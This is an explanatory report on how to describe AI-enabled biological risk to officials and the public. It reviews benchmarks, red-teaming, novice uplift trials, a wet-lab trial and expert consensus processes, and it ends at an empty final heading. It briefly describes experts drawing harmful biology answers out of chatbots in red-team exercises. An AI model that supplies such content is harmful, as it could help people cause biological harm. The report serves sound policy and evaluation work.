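# Communicating the Risk of AI-Enabled Biological Harm to Policymakers and the Public

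## What a high-level account of AI-enabled biological risk is for

AI-bio risk is the risk that artificial intelligence makes deliberate or accidental biological harm more likely or more severe. The subject draws on both machine learning and biosecurity, the field that works to prevent the misuse of dangerous biological agents. Governments had taken it up by 2023, when a White House executive order called for tests of whether AI makes biological and other weapons easier to develop (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). Few of the people who must act on such tests can check the science themselves, so they depend on specialists, who have had trouble deciding what to tell them.

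On 17 October 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, convened a working group on horizon scanning (watching for technical advances that might change the risk), risk assessment and evaluations. Nikki Teran, a consultant to NTI, summarised the meeting in *NTI bio Advances International Dialogue on AI Biosecurity Through Expert Working Groups*. Participants wanted better horizon scanning and standard ways for third parties to test AI models. Under risk assessment, they stressed "creating and communicating a high-level vision" of the biosecurity risks from AI. This meeting and a sister group's September meeting on safeguards for biological software together drew more than 50 experts from AI companies, universities and biosecurity organisations.

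People so close to the subject lacked an overall picture of it partly because they had hardly worked together. Both groups served the AIxBio Global Forum, an NTI project that had first met that April, with participants from Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India, Nigeria, Britain and the United States. Those present told NTI that there was no global platform for sharing good practice. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* (2024), a white paper published that July, described work on safeguards as fragmented and confined to a handful of mostly Western organisations. It listed a "shared vision" of risks and benefits first among the Forum's operational goals. One participant said that a country needs years of investment to benefit from AI but will face the risks even without investing.

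A high-level account is also useful because each specialist sees only part of the risk. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists the Forum's members, who include people from a DNA supplier, an AI laboratory, a vaccine coalition and an African centre for pathogen genomics. A discussant at the 2024 sessions valued this range of expertise, and saw some reason to think that AI will become much riskier as neighbouring fields such as laboratory automation advance. Nobody can judge that from the knowledge of one field alone. Nelson and Rose, writing in *Report launch* for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that without a calibrated understanding, people may overstate the threats or fail to notice them.

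### Assessment, account and recommendation

The working group asked for a shared vision, which in written form is a high-level account. It describes briefly, without technical detail, who could do what harm, how AI changes that, and how sure experts are. Readers easily confuse it with the technical work it is based on and with the policy advice that tends to follow. The table gives an example of each, all about untrained people who use chatbots for laboratory work. The top row describes a real trial, which Chan and colleagues summarise. The other two entries are illustrations.

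| Document | Question behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assessment | What can a model do? | In a randomised study of 153 people, access to mid-2025 chatbots did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though they made modest intermediate progress. |
| High-level account | What does that mean for the world? | Chatbots have so far helped untrained people more at the computer than at the bench, so lack of practical skill probably still stops many of them, though experts disagree about how much protection it gives. |
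| Recommendation | What should someone do? | Governments should pay for a new laboratory trial with each new generation of chatbots. |

Each step down the table adds a judgment. Moving from the trial to the account requires judging whether the tasks resembled what an attacker would face and whether newer models would do better. Moving from the account to the recommendation requires weighing costs and other uses of the money. An official could accept the account in full and still prefer to spend on hospitals. If a writer presents both as one argument, an official who dislikes the recommendation has a reason to doubt the account as well.

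Published documents mix the three in different proportions. More than 100 independent experts guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which gathers evidence on AI risks for governments. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes. NTI's public statement of July 2025 paired a list of risks with a call for action. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports an international expert consensus in one sentence: better AI is lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires, with potentially major risks to public health. A busy reader can remember that sentence, but it doesn't indicate how sure the experts are, and the trial in the table would surprise a reader who knew only that sentence.

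### The terms an account relies on

"AI" in this subject covers two different kinds of system. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are trained mainly on text. They can find and combine scientific information, help plan an experiment and suggest why one failed. Biological design tools are trained on biological data instead, and they predict or design molecules or genomes. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, call these tools "narrow but highly capable". Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries.

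The difference matters for safeguards. Developers can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but a biological design tool mostly works on sequences and structures, with no representation of what the user intends. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that refusal transfers poorly to design tools and that protection has to come from outside the model. Developers are also combining the two kinds by building agents, systems in which a language model plans a task and operates other software or laboratory robots. Claude has designed proteins that worked in laboratory tests. An official who reads only that "AI" can do something cannot tell which product or which users the claim concerns.

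*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a "biorisk chain" that runs from a malicious or misguided intention, through an idea, biological data, a living product, and growth and testing, to release. Nelson and Rose's centre examined the same span step by step to find where AI tools might contribute and where someone could intervene. Looking at each stage separately is useful because help at one stage may not carry over to the next. In the evidence that Chan and colleagues review, AI helps most with the digital stages and much less with the physical ones. They also distinguish lone actors, who gain mainly information and troubleshooting and remain short of skill, from organised groups, which can pool skills and equipment to turn information into action.

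Uplift is the usual word for how much better people do a task with AI than with a stated alternative, typically the internet alone. Writers do not use it consistently. The cyber section of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines it as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. Chan and colleagues define "capability uplift" as the ability of AI systems to do complex research faster and with less human expertise. The three definitions describe, respectively, people's performance on a task, the harm an actor caused and what an AI system can do, so a reader who sees "significant uplift" in a briefing should ask which of these the writer measured, and against what.

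Much of the argument about the physical stages is about tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Specialists have long considered it a barrier. An overview from the University of Cambridge suggests that AI could erode this barrier, especially as biotechnology becomes more automated. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) goes further and argues that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security.

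Dual use means that the same knowledge or tool can serve good and harmful ends. A model that speeds up vaccine research may also remove obstacles for an attacker, and the two users' questions can look alike. Synthesis screening is one defence that does not rely on the AI model to distinguish between those questions. Suppliers who make DNA to order check what each customer has ordered and who the customer is. Chan and colleagues regard this as a natural place for a safeguard because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule.

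### Readers and the decisions they face

Legislators and their staff decide whether to turn voluntary practice into law, and when. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their position an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. In the United States, no federal rule obliges AI companies to report users who ask how to injure or kill people, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that the Romanian agency Mediafax relayed in July 2026. Members of Congress have introduced bills to halt or limit AI research, but The National (2026) reported in September that none had become law. Common Dreams that month quoted Representative Greg Casar objecting that the country was "counting on AI corporations" to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily.

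Security and health officials decide where to apply their existing budgets and powers, so they need the account to be specific about stages and actors, even where it leaves out how anything works. Synthesis screening and disease surveillance act at different stages, and watching organised groups takes different resources from watching isolated individuals.

Scientists and their funders choose what to build, what to publish and how openly to release it. For the developer of a biological design tool, release may be the only decision they cannot reverse. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can no longer monitor a model's use or revoke access once they have published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The alternative is managed access, in which only vetted users receive the sensitive tool or data.

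Journalists have to decide whether a warning is news and how much of it they can confirm. The coverage of Anthropic's misuse report in September 2026 shows how much the wording of a warning can change. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, the Associated Press story (Ortutay, 2026), referred only to research that "could have led" to biological weapons. The full headline of The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* mentioned chemical weapons research, although the cases concerned biology.

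Members of the public have little information to help them decide how worried to be, whom to believe and what to ask of their representatives. The National quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic makes claims nobody can verify and that the media repeat them without asking questions. Others accuse AI companies of spreading panic to advertise how powerful their models are. Stronger wording from a company will not convince readers who suspect this, but a description that independent experts have agreed on might do better.

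### Why the account is hard to write

The evidence is uncertain. The laboratory trial had a largely negative result, but Chan and colleagues report a 2026 study of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The results do not contradict each other, since they concern different stages, but either one alone would mislead an official. Research is also difficult. Anyone who studies AI assistance with weapons, or publishes the results, risks accidentally breaking security laws or treaties, and governments classify much of the relevant data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by ASIS International. Findings also go out of date. In its September report, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological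 research. For current models, it wrote, "the evidence is no longer certain" (quoted in The Western Journal).

Some details are also hazardous to share. An official who hears that AI helps with a dangerous step will reasonably ask which step and how, but a full answer could be an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. In its 2024 white paper, NTI expected such hazards wherever people identify biological dangers, discuss worrying model outputs or explain how safeguards work. Outsiders would need largely these details to check the claim, so the writer has to ask for more trust than someone writing about, say, road safety.

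As of October 2026, no public source cited here documents a biological attack that AI enabled. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, published that month, found no public evidence that an AI agent had on its own started a biological weapons project or released a pathogen. That finding does not cover people who use AI as an assistant. The closest example of such use is in the Anthropic report. According to Fox Business's summary, the company described five instances of dual-use biological research and banned accounts. These were requests that the company detected and judged, and none led to an attack. People familiar with the dangerous exchanges that the Wall Street Journal described could not say whether the questions came from real attempts or from users testing the chatbots. Extremists have consulted chatbots before attacks. The New Republic's *How AI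 Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* cites at least five cases worldwide, but describes none of them as biological.

The absence of a case does not show that the risk is small, since a rare catastrophe would leave no record before the first one. But real cases persuade people most readily, and without one, some writers use a scenario instead. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, asks its readers to "imagine" a plague or famine created by one determined person with minimal training. Such a passage describes the harm but gives readers no way to judge its likelihood, and a writer who added particulars to make it more believable would soon reach details that should not be published.

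## Working out what the evidence supports

No AI-enabled biological attack has been documented, so writers of high-level accounts have to rely on tests. Some researchers question a model on its own, have experts try to draw dangerous answers out of it, or measure what people achieve with its help. Others use a biological design tool to make something and report whether it worked. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing estimates of uplift from these studies, which range from written questions to laboratory work.

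### Testing the model on its own

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers can run one quickly on each new model, so benchmarks are usually the most up-to-date evidence. The biology questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) mainly test knowledge that would help someone acquire a biological weapon, including some of the knowledge needed to work out why an experiment failed. On another benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, the leading model answered 43.8% of specialised troubleshooting questions correctly. Virologists answering within their own areas of expertise got 22.1% right, according to Chan and colleagues.

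A high score on the WMDP questions is good evidence that a model can supply expert knowledge. It is much weaker evidence that an untrained person could ask the right question, notice a wrong answer or carry out correct instructions. A common objection to the benchmark is that the real obstacle is getting materials and equipment. Its developers reply that automation and outsourced laboratory work may weaken that obstacle in future. That is a fair reason to run the test, but a benchmark score cannot confirm a prediction about laboratories.

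Newer benchmarks come closer to laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI created them out of concern that benchmarks built on charts and images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. The tasks still test how well a model interprets results from experiments that someone else has carried out.

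In red-teaming, experts try to make a model produce harmful material, which shows what a knowledgeable and persistent user can extract and whether the safeguards hold. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that the exercise usually ends as soon as harmful content appears, so it doesn't show whether a user could have acted on that content. Red-team reports also rarely establish what the same person could have found with a search engine. This missing comparison was central to a dispute in April 2026. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), biosecurity experts told the New York Times about detailed and alarming chatbot answers, and the companies replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

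### Novices at the computer

Uplift studies compare how similar people perform the same task with and without AI. Early studies found little benefit from AI. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI test of GPT-4 with 100 participants, which found at most a mild, statistically non-significant gain compared with using the internet. They also cite an exercise by RAND, an American policy research organisation, which found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that access to the chatbots of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with internet access.

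*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used models from mid-2025 and reached different results. In the study, 57 novices worked on hard problems from eight benchmarks, all of them *in silico*, meaning on a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long computing task, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks, and those with AI could consult several models and compare the answers.

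Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with AI. That is about 12 more right answers per hundred questions, with more than 80 still wrong. The paper also describes the gain as "4.16× more accurate", and others have repeated that figure, but the interval printed with it (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio. Odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, so the odds ratio here is larger than the ratio of the two percentages, which is roughly 3.4. An official will understand 5% and 17% more easily than either ratio.

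Novices with AI did better than experts without it on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, on one of them by 41% to 31%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their scores probably understate what experts can do. AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where the AI group scored 53% and the internet group 58%. The researchers suspect that AI gave no advantage there because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. If so, much of AI's help on other tasks may have been in finding the right source. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result harder to interpret.

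Two of the paper's statements are stronger than its data. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards. The results section shows only that these participants gave no indication of difficulty, and people do not always mention a problem. The discussion suggests that AI may be eroding tacit knowledge as a barrier, although every task took place on a computer and the researchers call the step to the laboratory an open question. Scale AI, where the lead researchers worked, went further when it presented the study to the public, writing that years of biology study can "in some cases, be approximated in hours". The novices got about one question in six right, which readers would be unlikely to guess from that line.

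Computer-based studies vary widely in size. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one that invited more than 7,000 people and ended with 527 usable "red teams" across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. The AI developer Reflection tested its Beam model with 20 people. Ten used Beam to write a plan and ten used another company's model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the others scored zero. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial could not establish this, because it had no group with the internet alone and so did not measure uplift over the internet. The groups were also very small. If a quarter of all novices could succeed with a model's help, a group of ten would still contain no successes about one time in eighteen.

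### The wet-lab trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of AI assistance in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle living material and chemicals. The researchers' organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience, though half came from biological fields. It randomly assigned 77 to a group with chatbots and the internet and 76 to a group with the internet alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of two funders. Each funder had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

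Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in an equipped laboratory in 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a kind of virus not known to cause disease. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants chose their own materials from a stock list. The chatbots ran without the safety classifiers that normally filter dangerous biology, so those filters cannot explain a poor result. The judges did not know which group had produced each sample.

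Before the trial, the researchers registered their main measure, the number of people who would complete the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of those rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent with AI greatly reducing success, having no effect, or raising success to about two and a half times the internet group's rate. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher rate.

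The trial was inconclusive because hardly anyone finished. When planning its size, the researchers had assumed that 18.8% of participants (about 14 people) would succeed without AI and 40.4% (about 31) would succeed with it. At the completion rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

Results on the separate tasks lean towards a modest benefit from AI. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 53 people succeeded with AI and 42 without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on that task. The researchers divided the four tasks after the initial skills exercise into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed every step except the final one of one core task. The AI group had no such lead on the main measure, which was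 completing all three core tasks.

Because the data were sparse, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 of 100 novices would manage such a task with the internet alone, about 28 would manage it with AI, with an interval from 15 to 52. The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. Researchers choose a post-hoc analysis when they already know how a trial went, so this result deserves less weight than the measure they registered beforehand. The analysis still makes a very large average effect unlikely for these novices and these models.

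The researchers suggest that models with expert-level benchmark scores helped so little because experts write benchmark questions in expert vocabulary, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Four in ten members of the AI group never uploaded an image for a chatbot to examine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn manual technique better by watching it. The AI group became less convinced that chatbots were helping as the weeks passed.

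### What the transcripts changed

Some readers took the result as proof that tacit knowledge still protects against misuse. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked that interpretation against participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. SecureBio and RAND published the analysis in November 2026. SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation whose staff also worked on the Zhang study. The analysis looked closely at one of the core tasks, in which participants had to choose materials and a method at the computer and then do the bench work.

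Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials and 12 succeeded. The notebooks suggest that lack of manual skill was not the main obstacle, although it looked that way in the original analysis, which counted 56 people as having requested the right materials. Many people had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more chose a method that could not work. That left 29 people whose plan could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did succeed, about twice the rate implied by the earlier count.

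The finding weakens the claim that the trial measured a lack of manual skill as the barrier, because chatbots frequently gave wrong advice at a step that needed no manual skill. But the 41% is an upper estimate. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that people who planned badly might have failed at the lab bench anyway, and the 29 may have been the more careful participants.

They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. This forecast is plausible, but it is based on computer checks and still needs confirmation from a laboratory trial.

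The usual summary, that AI helps novices with computer-based work but not laboratory work, seems too simple when the transcripts are compared with the Zhang study. Both studies used models from the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Novices improved greatly on computer-based questions in one study, but in the other they received bad advice on a computer-based choice that determined whether their laboratory work could succeed. An average gain across many separate questions may not be enough for a project in which one wrong answer ruins the rest of the work.

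### Demonstrations with biological design tools

Studies of novices help assess whether AI lets more people cause harm that is already possible. AI design tools might also enable worse harm than anyone could cause before. The evidence on this second risk consists mostly of demonstrations by skilled scientists.

In the best-known example, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used AI models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs produced viruses that infected and killed bacteria in the laboratory. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the two institutions said in August 2026 that generative AI had helped to compose a complete, functional genome for the first time. These viruses do not infect people, and researchers study them partly as possible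 treatments for bacterial infections.

The demonstration shows that a model can generate a complete, working genome. It had no comparison group and did not involve novices, so it does not measure uplift. Chan and colleagues distinguish between generating a genome-scale sequence, constructing a viable organism and generating one with hazardous properties. By their account, no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish with laboratory confirmation. They also cite later work in which working designs stayed close to known natural sequences, but note that limited novelty does not remove the safety concern. The statement "AI has designed working viruses" is therefore true but likely to mislead readers who think of influenza. Adding "that infect bacteria" would prevent most of the misunderstanding.

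Biological design tools normally require expertise, but a chatbot that operated them for the user might reduce how much is needed. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading language models for RAND. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, and all did worse when the question described a realistic project. Agents could operate two of the tools on simple exercises, but most were inconsistent, and companies' closed models often refused or were blocked by filters. The study covers only the first stages of using such tools, so it does not show that a novice could obtain a dangerous design.

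### Why public evidence is thin

No one can ethically run the most direct experiment, in which people try to make a weapon with and without AI. Real-world uplift studies also carry the greatest legal risks, including violating the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers therefore often use "benign proxy tasks", harmless procedures that resemble dangerous ones, such as making pharmaceuticals or growing low-risk bacteria.

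How much we can learn from a proxy depends on how closely it resembles the real task, which is hard to establish without attempting the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks for similarity and trusting a proxy only where it has already predicted performance on related tasks. A proxy can make the real task look easier or harder than it is. Active Site gave its novices a stocked laboratory and separate, simplified tasks, which an attacker would not have. It also forbade them to study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, restrictions an attacker would not face.

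Governments are especially likely to classify data on how states use AI, so anyone writing for the public should acknowledge that they probably know more about how students use it than about how weapons programmes do. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also found that many of the public studies lacked peer review or independent replication.

Trials are also slow. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation with a senior researcher on the Active Site trial, reports that such a trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. AI companies release new models much faster than that.

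### Writing one result three ways

Most officials will learn of the wet-lab trial from a single sentence. An alarming version might read: "A major trial has found that AI makes novices 40% more likely to succeed in building a virus." The 40% comes from the post-hoc estimate of 1.42, which is for a typical single task. "Building a virus" implies the whole sequence of tasks, which fewer people completed with AI than without. "Has found" presents an estimate as a fact, and the sentence omits the interval around that estimate, which includes the possibility of no benefit.

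A writer can also mislead with an exact figure. Quantum Zeitgeist's headline *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* reports the trial's number correctly but omits that 55% of participants without AI succeeded at the same task, so a reader may credit the chatbot with the full 69%.

The dismissive version, "A randomised trial has shown that AI does not help amateurs do dangerous laboratory work", claims too much. The trial failed to detect a difference in completed sequences, but it was too small, given how few people finished, to rule out a useful one. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers with a non-significant result to test whether the effect falls within limits set in advance, instead of claiming "no significant difference". The present tense in "does not help" is also wrong, because it extends a result from 2025 to every later model.

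A faithful version needs more words:

In a summer 2025 trial, 4 of 77 novices with access to chatbots completed a demanding series of laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet. The chatbots may have helped modestly with individual tasks, but too few people finished to settle the question, and newer models may help more.

If space is short, a writer can cut the numbers before cutting the date or the uncertainty. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* keeps both in its summary, reporting that as of mid-2025 the models gave no statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure, which gave the team "some confidence there was not a large effect".

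The date matters because results about language models age quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By their measure, 44% had expired and another 34% had weakened. Most of the expired findings described failures that newer models no longer show. The sample did not cover biological uplift, so the percentages do not apply to it. But the wet-lab result depended partly on wrong advice from chatbots, a kind of failure that tends to disappear. Participants also worked without GPT-5 for most of the trial, receiving it on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the end.

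## Bringing experts to a common assessment

Experts who have read the same trials can disagree about what the results mean, and few officials have time to hear from every expert. Groups of experts therefore try to write one assessment that many of them can accept. Their procedure affects how firmly the assessment is worded and whose doubts remain in it.

### Who takes part and who writes

RAND and NTI held a workshop in Paris on 11 February 2025, alongside an international AI summit. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* summarises the workshop, and Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues (2025) published the proceedings under the same title that September. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation, held a roundtable in Washington in June 2025 and gave its account in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026).

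Other groups spent longer. A committee wrote the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) for the US Department of Defense. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* came out of a dialogue, mainly about military AI, that includes Chinese, Russian and American experts. It is by INHR, which has a base in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

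| Group | People involved | Preparation | Who wrote the text | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND and NTI workshop | About 25 experts from government, industry and research | Questionnaires, then three sessions | Seven named authors | RAND |
| Federation of American Scientists roundtable | More than 50 experts, including congressional staff | Three background papers, then a meeting | FAS | The authors alone |
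| National Academies committee | 12 members serving as individuals | Three public meetings | The committee | The committee and the National Academies |
| Bengio and colleagues | Over 30 writers, plus reviewers from many countries | Successive drafts and outside review | The writing team | The Chair, Yoshua Bengio |
| INHR/CNAS dialogue | Experts from 13 countries, serving as individuals | Meetings from May 2024 through 2025 | Drafters including CNAS experts | 15 organisations that endorsed it |

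A questionnaire lets people commit to an opinion before they hear a senior colleague's. A background paper gives everyone the same starting point, which saves time but gives its author early influence. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which paid for the FAS roundtable, wrote the background paper on how to frame the risks. He wrote in measured terms, warning against both complacency and hyperbole and citing early studies that found little benefit to attackers.

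The FAS write-up reports that "several" participants stressed that chatbots could lower barriers, while "others" focused on design tools that could increase the maximum possible harm. A reader cannot tell whether "several" means five people or twenty-five. FAS also lists policy options and notes that participants do not necessarily endorse them.

No country can veto the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to an advisory panel, but the panel gave only technical feedback, which the writers took up "where appropriate". The writers can therefore keep a finding that a government dislikes. But an official might easily assume that the governments involved have agreed to the report's claims about biology, when they have not.

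At the National Academies, nine outside reviewers commented on a draft. The institution neither asked them to endorse the conclusions nor showed them the final version. One reviewer, T. Greg McKelvey Jr. of RAND, co-wrote the 2025 paper arguing that reliance on tacit knowledge creates a false sense of security. The committee concluded that physical production is still a significant bottleneck. Because the reviewers' comments are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether he objected or, if he did, how the committee responded.

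Members of the INHR/CNAS working group spoke for themselves, and organisations decided afterwards whether to endorse the text. CNAS experts helped draft it, but CNAS has a policy of not making institutional endorsements. Russians took part in the wider dialogue, but no Russian organisation is listed among the endorsers. Those who disagree can stay off the list, but the procedure leaves no record of their reasons.

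### How a correct finding ages

The National Academies committee found that how much biological design tools add to someone's ability to cause harm depends on the complexity of the task. Available tools could already design simple molecules such as toxins, though the committee expected any resulting harm to be local. The tools might be able to model some features that make an existing pathogen more harmful, but poor data limited them. No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could be used to train such a tool. In every case, someone would still have to make the product in a laboratory.

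A year later, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran, 2026) reported that researchers had used the genome model Evo to generate 302 new versions of a bacteriophage, 16 of which worked. The committee's finding still holds if read narrowly. The researchers guided the model towards one known virus, so it is debatable whether the new versions were designed "from scratch", and the committee was mainly worried about agents that could cause epidemics. But a briefing note that shortened the finding to "AI cannot design viruses" would have been out of date within about a year.

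The committee had good access to the research. Its consultant, Brian Hie, wrote its background paper on AI models and worked at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, the two institutions that carried out the bacteriophage work. Even so, a committee can establish only what tools can do when it assesses them.

The original sentence included the word "currently", which people tend to drop when they repeat a finding. A date is more useful, provided that it is the date of the evidence. The committee's public meetings ended in October 2024, five months before publication. RAND and FAS each took about seven months to publish what their experts had discussed. One participant at the FAS roundtable pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models created in 2022. A more durable version of the committee's finding would read:

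As of late 2024, no available AI tool could design a complete virus from scratch. This claim needs rechecking whenever researchers report a new genome model.

The second sentence follows the committee's own advice to use an "if-then" strategy, in which a new dataset or ability triggers a fresh assessment. One of the committee's examples was a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus" (one that can copy itself). The bacteriophage work produced 16 working viruses from 302 designs, a success rate of about 5%. The example includes no figure for "predictably", so two careful readers could disagree about whether that work met the condition. Participants in Paris also favoured if-then thresholds, and Attal-Juncqua and colleagues report that the participants wanted specific, measurable indicators. A later project, *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological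 Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence*, includes another consensus study to clarify which models and data could generate such threats.

### Why two assessments differ in urgency

An official who read both the National Academies report and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* might conclude that the experts disagreed. The Academies' news release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), put the benefits first. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues highlighted that several AI companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

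Much of the difference comes from what each group examined. The National Academies committee studied biological design tools and excluded general chatbots. It used no classified information and did not intend its work as a threat assessment. Its sponsors had asked for a balanced understanding of benefits and risks. Bengio and colleagues studied general-purpose AI and deliberately focused on the risks of the most capable systems. It is quite possible both that design tools cannot yet produce a new pandemic virus and that chatbots can help a novice use existing knowledge.

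Timing also contributed, because the two reports appeared eleven months apart. Anthropic, for example, activated its additional safeguards in May 2025, after the Academies published their report.

Neither report's tone directly measures the danger. "Could not rule out" means that a test was too limited to exclude the possibility that AI helps, not that anyone had shown that it does. The Academies' calmer account also had little evidence behind it, and the committee itself noted a ["distinct lack of empirical data"] on the biosecurity risks of these tools. A week after the release, a committee member wrote in The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian". An official can use both reports if each summary specifies which AI systems it covers.

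### Repeating the assessment

NTI repeats its assessment at short intervals to keep it from going out of date. The working group that met in October 2024 had asked for horizon scanning. For the first scan, published by NTI in March 2026, Teran interviewed 21 experts in late 2025. Teran is the only named author, so the interviewees did not have to negotiate the wording. A section on open questions sets out their disagreements. Some considered genome models such as Evo revolutionary, while others found them underwhelming. Some thought biology already had enough data for major advances, while others thought the data too messy and incomplete. Teran does not report how many people held each view.

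The spring 2026 edition of *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) described technical progress since the first scan as steady and incremental. The bigger changes were in policy. In February, two US senators from different parties had introduced a bill to make synthesis screening mandatory. Researchers had also published several uplift trials, with mixed results, and AI companies were investing more in biology. Anthropic, for instance, had bought a drug-discovery start-up.

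Expectations about laboratory automation had become more cautious. The first scan predicted progress within 18 months towards laboratories that can run with no people in the room. By spring, GPT-5 had designed and run 36,000 experiments in a joint project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. But the experts noted that automated laboratories could still run only certain workflows and lacked the flexibility of a human researcher.

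The spring scan covered developments up to 1 April 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI announced more capable models later that month, so Teran added a supplement before publication under the heading "Step-Changes in Frontier LLM Capabilities". Both companies judged that their new models could meaningfully help users with some technical background, though not at the level of an expert working on a novel catastrophic weapon. The most striking advance was in cybersecurity, but performance on biological benchmarks had also improved. The introduction described progress as incremental, so an official who read only that section would not have learned about these newer models.

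### What agreement costs

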